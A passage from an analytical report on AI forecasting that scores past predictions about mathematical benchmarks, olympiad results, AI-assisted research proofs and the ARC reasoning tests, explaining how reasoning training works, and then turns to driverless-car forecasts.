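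After the second year, Steinhardt ranked his own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, about equal at the top. AI experts in a separate 2022 tournament came next, followed by the tournament's *superforecasters* (people with strong forecasting records on other subjects) and then Hypermind. Hypermind had done better than Steinhardt on MATH that year, but its MMLU forecast was far too low. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its forecasts for 2024 partly by comparing them with Metaculus forecasts.

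The comparison is less impressive because Steinhardt and the Metaculus users made these forecasts after seeing Minerva. Many of the superforecasters had not seen it when they made their first forecasts, and put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024. In another tournament, Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing, according to an Open Philanthropy analysis. If that pattern is general, forecasters' main mistake may be to underestimate how much progress developers can make with the computing they have.

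The tournament's 2024 questions have since resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the actual MATH outcome a 21.4% probability and the superforecasters 9.3%. For MMLU, the figures were 25% and 7.2%. Steinhardt was therefore right to rank the experts higher on AI, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects. He suspects that experts do better when they write down probabilities than when they talk informally, which is a reason to be wary of most quoted remarks about missing breakthroughs.

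### Did MATH need a breakthrough?

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that making models bigger would not be enough to do well on MATH. The largest PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and it scored 8.8% even with worked solutions to imitate. Nobody could have afforded to reach 40% by scale alone. Wei and colleagues published their prompting method in January 2022, and majority voting over written-out solutions appeared that March. Both were improvements in method that came after the forecast, so the milder statement by Hendrycks and colleagues, that MATH would need "new algorithmic advancements", holds up fairly well.

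The stronger statement about conceptual breakthroughs has not held up. Most of Minerva's gain came from training on mathematical text that anyone could have collected in 2021, which this report counts as scaling. Lewkowycz and colleagues call that dataset their paper's main novelty. Written-out steps were not new, because Hendrycks and colleagues had already tested them and explained why they might help later. Voting is the only part of Minerva with no counterpart in the MATH paper, and a somewhat larger model could probably have passed 40% without it. OpenAI's general-purpose model davinci-002 scored 19.1% in the same tests, more than twice the score of the largest PaLM, so Google's dataset was not the only way to make progress. Minerva therefore counts as a new combination with a lot of scaling.

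Hendrycks and colleagues made their necessity claim conditional on the trend continuing, and it did not continue. But a reader in 2021 would have taken the estimate of 10³⁵ parameters as evidence that MATH was a long way from being solved, and it was very poor evidence of that.

The verdict also depends on what counts as doing well. The MATH paper says that even 40% would be impressive. Models reached the higher standard of the gold medallist's 90% only in 2024, with the help of reasoning training. In June 2023, a version of GPT-4 scored 69.6%. OpenAI's researchers had a model write solutions to practice problems, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained on those. They meant only to teach it a tidier format. Steinhardt put the improvement over Minerva at 18 points and guessed that training on these solutions contributed eight of them. He attributed 11 to a larger and better-trained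 model with more data, and subtracted one because the model had less specifically mathematical training.

By early 2025, several models were scoring about 97% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models from each other.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder than most of MATH. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two 4.5-hour sessions. A program cannot mark an ordinary written proof by comparing its last line with an answer key. Majority voting doesn't help much either, because two correct proofs of the same statement rarely match.

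In the winter of 2021–22, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts in the 2022 tournament gave a gold-level result by July 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. After Minerva came out, Metaculus users shortened their estimate of the wait for a gold medal from about ten years to about seven.

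In July 2024, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. One of them, AlphaProof, worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It learned much as AlphaZero had learned chess, with proof steps in place of moves. A language model translated a large collection of problems into Lean, AlphaProof searched for proofs, and each proof that passed the check became training material for the next round. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. People had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them.

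The gold-level systems of 2025, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were instead general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the normal time limit and without a proof checker. Developers had improved these models with reasoning training and let them use a lot of computation on each problem. Google's version explored several possible solutions at once before settling on one. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that both companies' models scored 35 points. Both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth.

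The start-up Harmonic also reached a gold-level score in 2025, with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. Formal proof checking and reasoning in plain English both worked, so neither can have been indispensable. AlphaProof was a new combination of existing ideas, since its main ingredients (transformers, AlphaZero's way of learning, and Lean itself) were all public before Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts. The 2025 language models offer a better case for a breakthrough, but it depends on whether reasoning training counts as a new idea. AlphaProof also weakens that case, because it had come within a point of gold a year earlier using a different method.

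In July 2026 AI systems got full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports perfect scores for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). RedNote said that the olympiad's organisers had marked its model's solutions and that the rules banned human help. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points.

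## Research mathematics

Whoever sets an olympiad problem knows that it has a fairly short solution, but a research mathematician may not know whether a conjecture is true or whether existing methods can settle it. Some experts who expected AI to win olympiad medals therefore thought original proofs would take much longer, or would need a different kind of AI.

### Forecasts that gave a reason

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. Terence Tao, who holds a Fields Medal (the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40), looked at some of the hardest problems and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. He thought models would have too little training data, since the relevant literature on such a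 problem might amount to a dozen papers. This shortage would call for a new kind of AI only if models could not apply what they had learned elsewhere.

Tao came closer to saying that AI needed a conceptual breakthrough in June 2025, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that mathematicians have something like a sense of smell that lets them tell early when an approach won't work, and that it was unclear how to give AI the same ability. AlphaZero had acquired such a sense for chess and Go positions, and he thought an AI that had one for proof strategies might start to compete with human mathematicians. That December he wrote that he doubted current tools could reach "genuine" artificial general intelligence, though he credited them with a kind of general cleverness. He gave no timeline in either case.

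Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has persuaded many mathematicians to use the proof-checking language Lean, raised a different problem in a December 2024 blog post. OpenAI had just announced that its model o3 could solve about a quarter of FrontierMath. Buzzard pointed out that FrontierMath answers are numbers, whereas researchers mostly want proofs that are correct and understandable. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, as Minerva sometimes did, so a high score on FrontierMath was weak evidence that a model could write such proofs.

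### Forecasts that gave only a date

Other forecasters gave a date or a probability without saying what AI lacked. One group answered a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran around the start of 2025.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace's team | 2016 | AI routinely proves theorems fit for top journals in about 2059 | Arguably 2026 |
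| Tao | 2023 | AI is a trustworthy research co-author by 2026, if used properly | Broadly right |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician | March 2025 | 3:1 against AI independently writing papers as good as the year's best by 2030 | By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 20% chance that AI writes a paper fit for a top journal or conference in 2026 | Ambiguous in August |
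| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | Proof in November 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was remarkably accurate, even though the forecasters seemed likely to overshoot. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part, mostly readers of the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The median forecasts were also close on three of the survey's other four benchmarks, and on the fourth, a set of cybersecurity tasks, AI beat the forecast by 20 points. The forecasters had a good starting point for FrontierMath, because the survey's reference score rose from 2% to 24% when the organisers added o3. They could also extend the trend by a year without taking a view on whether AI needed conceptual breakthroughs.

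The result doesn't settle Tao's forecast, because he was commenting on the hardest problems and the 40.7% covers easier ones too. An October 2025 entry in *AI in math*, Epoch AI's index of its research, reports that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once and that less than 70% were within reach. Another entry from the same month describes Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as helpful for research but limited in creativity.

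Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, scored her own predictions in August 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's olympiad, and a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. People whose views she respects told her then that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish. AI solved the olympiad problem in July. By mid-August AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, but several people told her that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. Cotra called the 20% forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

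### From small improvements to famous conjectures

A year earlier, AI's contributions to research had been modest. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write programs, scores them automatically, and asks the model to improve the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

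In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old statement about when one system of polynomials can be reversed by another. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the result.

Two months later, an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The proof adds an external force to the fluid. The prize rules allow this if the force is "smooth" (mathematically well behaved), but Scientific American reported that some experts saw it as a loophole, because the method depends on the force and may not extend to a fluid without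 one.

The results then came very quickly. On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could do substantially better. The paper lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a million numbers that saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overheads, so it won't make software faster in practice. But any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption, which computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems were hard. The second assumption concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the paper lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

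The next day OpenAI released hundreds more results. On 26 October it added a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture says that even a wave that focuses very sharply does so only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*). Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and implies two other central conjectures. The same release included a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption used in hundreds of papers about which problems computers can solve quickly.

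### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 5,762,209 primes below 100 million, and the true number is 5,761,455, which is 754 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error can never grow much faster than the square root of the limit you count up to. For a limit of 100 million, the error would be no more than about 7,300.

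Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places every point where the function equals zero on a single vertical line, where the real part of s is ½.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". It also reported that the Fields medallist James Maynard saw no way to get from these approaches to a proof.

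In October AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maynard may well have been right about the August approaches, because the successful proof seems to have started somewhere else. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline begins with an argument OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. If a new mathematical approach was needed, turning it into a proof took about six weeks.

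The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which involves counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high *multiplicity* at every solution, meaning that each solution counts as a zero many times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions.

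Multiplicity normally depends on differentiation, and there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge credits Claude with getting around this by suggesting a long chain of *theta lifts*, a known operation that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each link takes the place of one extra repeat, and the chain has √X links for primes up to X. Alpöge expected this line alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

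He published the proof only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the result using four criteria from the blog of Buzzard's Xena Project:

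1. The library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked the proof and found that it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Just before the announcement, Metaculus users expected an answer in about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Claude had put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

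Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that this result avoids a selection problem that affected the earlier ones. When AI solves a dozen conjectures out of thousands, they may just be the ones that suited it, but people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades. This is a good point, although AI companies tried many famous problems in 2026 and the failures get less publicity. A list fixed in advance would be a better test. Epoch AI announced one in September, made up of 68 significant problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August. Each AI system has a fixed budget to prove or disprove them.

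### Did AI need a new idea, or have one?

The claim that "original proofs will need new ideas" can mean that engineers need new ideas before AI can do research, or that the AI itself needs new ideas about mathematics. Tao's remark about smell is mainly about the engineering, while Maynard's was about the mathematics and implied nothing about how to build an AI.

Little public evidence exists about the engineering, because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed far more about the proofs than about the models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the company's 6 October results to an "internal frontier model". Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, so large teams of agents were not essential. Anthropic's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis was more elaborate,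 involving 60 sub-agents and 650 failed ideas, according to Scientific American. The known facts about the 3SUM result are that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

None of these accounts attributes the results to a new method of building AI, or separates the contribution of scale from that of reasoning training. The lack of any credit to a new method is weak evidence that none was involved, since companies have commercial reasons to keep one secret. The Jacobian result is somewhat better evidence, because Claude Fable 5 is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing code, so a special kind of AI for mathematics evidently wasn't necessary. It isn't known whether the 2026 models contain some unpublished idea that earlier ones lacked, so Tao's 2025 remark can't be scored as a claim that a breakthrough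 was necessary. Someone who made that claim in 2019 has a better case, since reasoning training was still years away.

The evidence on whether AI can have mathematical ideas changed during 2026. The Navier–Stokes proof was a poor example of AI having such ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* traces the proof's approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insisted that they deserve credit for the key ideas. Anthropic likewise said the August result on zeros drew on decades of work by mathematicians.

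The local smoothing proof is a better example, because its key step is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The Riemann proof is better still, though Alpöge contributed a good deal to it. By his account, he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and he picked the analogous situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Alpöge therefore did some of the choosing where to look, which is much of what Tao meant by "smell". No person seems to have guided the work on most of the 6 October results after the first prompt, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the model followed a hopeless path.

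Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to professionals but turned out to be excellent. The comparison seems fair for the chain of theta lifts. AlphaGo found the move with a new combination of known methods, which suggests that an AI may have new ideas about its subject without any new idea in its design.

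### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The number theorist Michael Harris made a related argument in *Quanta Magazine* in 2019. He wrote that mathematicians value the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as the start of an open-ended conversation and have little need for a computer to certify it.

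The medallists conceded the milestone, so they were not changing it to protect a failed forecast. OpenAI has also moved towards their view. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company describes its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

The Riemann proof is an extreme case of the problem. Mathematicians are sure it is correct, but hardly anyone can yet say why it works. With help from three AI models, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide by 22 November. The guide still assumes thirteen statements without proof and covers only part of what Alpöge proved.

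Mathematicians may not take long to understand AI's proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked that proof, unlike other recent ones by AI. Three days after finishing his draft, Rubinstein was checking a shortened version of the Riemann proof, and Alpöge expects much simpler arguments to follow. Buzzard asked in 2024 for proofs that are correct and that people can understand. AI has produced a correct proof for the most famous problem in mathematics, but so far people are doing much of the work to make it understandable.

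## Abstract reasoning puzzles: the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a Google engineer, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, however hard people find the task. He wrote that developers can give a program as much skill as they like, either by writing their own knowledge into it, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by giving a learning program unlimited practice.

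Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores situations in a table with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the closest match. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would fail in a situation unlike those in the table. He thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but weaker players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

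Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

### The puzzles

To measure this, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles, and kept 200 of them private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and must draw the second, with every cell correct. The rules involve only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting, symmetry and containment.

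In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. Suppose that in the first pair, the red shape starts above a blue square, with four empty rows between them, and ends up four rows lower. In the second pair, it starts to the left of the square and moves six columns right. "Move red until it touches blue" fits both pairs, while "move red down four rows" fits only the first. If the new grid has a blue square in columns 2 and 3 and a red bar level with it in column 9, the bar should end up in column 4.

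People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Chollet has said that average people scored about 85%.

### What Chollet forecast

In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear to be "approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning. He suggested writing a programming language for grid operations and having a computer search for programs that reproduce the examples. He gave no date, and he warned that his claims about the test were "highly speculative".

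Chollet was more specific in June 2024, when he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, worth over $1 million. In a podcast interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel asked what it would mean if the biggest language model reached 80% on ARC within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that one would, but said a developer might manage it by training on millions of similar puzzles. He regarded language models as huge stores of memorised patterns, and said that scaling made them more useful but did not increase their intelligence "one bit".

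Patel replied that many believers in scaling also thought models needed something more, such as extra computation on hard problems or some reinforcement learning, but expected it to be fairly easy to add. Chollet disagreed: "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything." Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years".

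### From 0% to 87.5%

These are some ARC-AGI-1 scores up to the end of 2024. They come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | First contest winner, searching combinations of hand-written operations | About 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Up to 32% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a genetic algorithm and a code interpreter | 53% |
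| 2024 | Prize entry using test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |

The o1 and Claude results come from Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

In *test-time training*, the program trains a copy of its model on each puzzle's examples before answering. Jack Cole, an early user of the technique, had reached 35% by June 2024 with a model less than a five-hundredth the size of GPT-3. Chollet told Patel that without this step such a model gets 1% or 2%. Cole had also trained his model on millions of computer-generated puzzles, although Chollet had tried to design puzzles that would be hard to generate.

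Chollet reported the o3 results himself in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The cheaper run cost about $27 a puzzle and the more expensive one $4,560, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. In both runs, the model wrote about 56,000 tokens (fragments of text) per sample. The run costs are rough because ARC Prize has repriced them twice using other OpenAI models' rates. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each.

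OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet's rules allow that, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how much the training helped.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in each puzzle, and people need about five minutes to solve one. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it. The best entry in the 2025 contest, where programs must run on limited hardware, scored 24% at a cost that ARC Prize estimated at $0.20 a puzzle. In December 2026 four teams passed the contest's 85% target, and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Commercial models, which don't face the hardware limit, do slightly better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

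ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small computer games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a program's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. The ratio is squared, so taking twice as many actions earns 25% for a level and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. Each game counts as solvable by people because at least two of its ten testers finished it.

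When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%.

Part of that jump came from the software around the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% also relied on such features. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The record with the standard software in December was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 scored 100% with OpenAI's features and 70.3% without them.

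ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the organisers were wrong to expect AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% was still expensive, at about $340 a game compared with less than $20 for human testers.

### How reasoning training works

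OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first widely known products of reasoning training. OpenAI has not published its full method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a version in January 2025:

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text, and collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including all its working.
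3. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the text of the better attempts becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.
5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats over a large number of problems.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, so the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the correct attempts considerably more likely because they scored 0.75 above average, and makes the wrong ones slightly less likely because they scored 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, which probably explains why it became so useful only after years of scaling.

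Reasoning training doesn't give a model human text to copy, as next-word prediction does, so the model can use any steps that lead to a correct answer. These include checking its work and starting again, which people seldom write down. The trained model still writes one word at a time, but it learns to write more when a problem is hard, and so uses more computation on it. Through this training alone, DeepSeek's model went from about 16% to over 70% on an American mathematics contest.

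### Was this the missing idea?

Chollet thought so. He called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that nobody could have got its results by applying more computing power to GPT-4. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives good evidence for this, reporting that even the latest language models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason or adapt while answering. By then, more than six years of scaling up next-word prediction had not solved the puzzles.

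But the methods combined in reasoning training already existed in June 2024. Developers had used reinforcement learning on AlphaGo and on chatbots, and having models write out their steps had been standard for two years. In 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, which was close to reasoning training. Patel described the combination in his question, three months before OpenAI released o1. Measured against Chollet's 2024 remarks, reasoning training was a new combination of existing methods.

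His 2019 claim is easier to defend. At the time, nobody had published a way to reward a general language model for reaching correct answers through written-out steps, so the idea was new by this report's definition. It is less clear that the idea was necessary. Two of the systems in the table passed 50% without it, and Chollet mentions that the combined answers of a large group of contest programs that were cheap to run scored 81%, which is higher than o3's cheaper run and close to the human average. Test-time training might well have solved the test within a few years.

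These other methods also fit Chollet's broader argument, because they too make a system adapt to the puzzle in front of it. He was right that a bigger model with fixed parameters and no time to think would not do well. That makes his necessity claim one of the more successful ones so far, even if no single idea has been shown to be indispensable. The form of the solution surprised him, since he had recommended searching for programs in a formal language and o3 worked in ordinary words. (He guessed that it searched among many possible chains of reasoning, but called this speculation.)

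Chollet's doubt about the date held up much worse. OpenAI's o3 passed 80% six months after the interview, at least in the expensive run. Chollet has argued that systems like o3 are more than language models, and he describes o3 as a search guided by a language model. But in the interview he had counted Cole's program as a language-model approach even though it adapted to each puzzle, so o3 should probably count too. He did write that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

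The view of the believers in scaling whom Patel described has held up rather well. They roughly agreed with Chollet about what was missing but disagreed about how hard it would be to add. When Chollet answered that it was "everything", he was describing its importance. A well-funded company can build even a very important addition quickly, so anyone who took his answer as a reason to expect a long wait was mistaken. Chollet himself only partly made that mistake.

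Later progress on the ARC tests seems to have needed fewer new ideas. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87% and 76% on the public leaderboards of the two 2026 contests. It uses an open-source language model, compressed to fit on a few graphics chips, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component, which is consistent with incremental engineering. Commercial developers have disclosed too little about their models for anyone to tell whether their progress was also incremental.

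### Are the new tests moving the goalposts?

Critics have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. Chollet answered in 2019 that we can infer general intelligence when a person plays chess well, because the person had to learn the game, but a chess program may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers. On this view, chess was a bad test of machine intelligence, and people were right to stop using it.

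ARC Prize gives two main reasons for replacing its own tests. It wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". It also suspects that developers have trained their models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers that stand for colours, and in one test Google's Gemini 3 referred to the correct colour for each number although nobody had told it the code. If the suspicion is right, some of the models' skill on the first two tests came from training on similar puzzles, as Chollet described. The organisers deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

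These are good reasons, and the practice looks honest in most respects. ARC Prize still publishes scores on all three tests, so anyone can check an old forecast against the test it was about. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, well before o3. The organisers also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Interpretations of a high score have changed, though. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn, from a few examples, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level intelligence. In December 2024 he wrote that passing ARC "does not equate to achieving AGI", and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He had warned that his 2019 claim might prove wrong, and it apparently did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the tests measure aptitude for one class of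 puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related ones.

Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Without a stopping point like this, new tests could be added forever, and no result could disprove the claim that AI needs conceptual breakthroughs. That point seems to be getting closer. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model scored above 85%, ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

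Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent genuinely new ideas, which most people also find hard. Chollet's stopping point requires tests that ordinary people find easy. Unless the designers find a kind of invention that fits this requirement, ARC-AGI-4 will not be such a test, though it will still measure something worth knowing.

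## Driverless cars and adversarial images

The forecasts in the earlier cases mostly erred by putting success too far off. Carmakers made the opposite mistake. Between 2015 and 2020, several decided that known methods were good enough and announced dates for driverless cars that were only a few years away.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told *Fortune* in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years off. "I think we have all the pieces", he said, and what remained was to refine them and make them work in many different places. The following June he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". At a Tesla event in April 2019, he and his engineers argued that people drive using their eyes, so cameras and a large neural network should be enough, and that customers' cars would supply examples of unusual situations.

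| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla rides with no supervisor in seven cities by November 2026 |
| Ford | August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021 | Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
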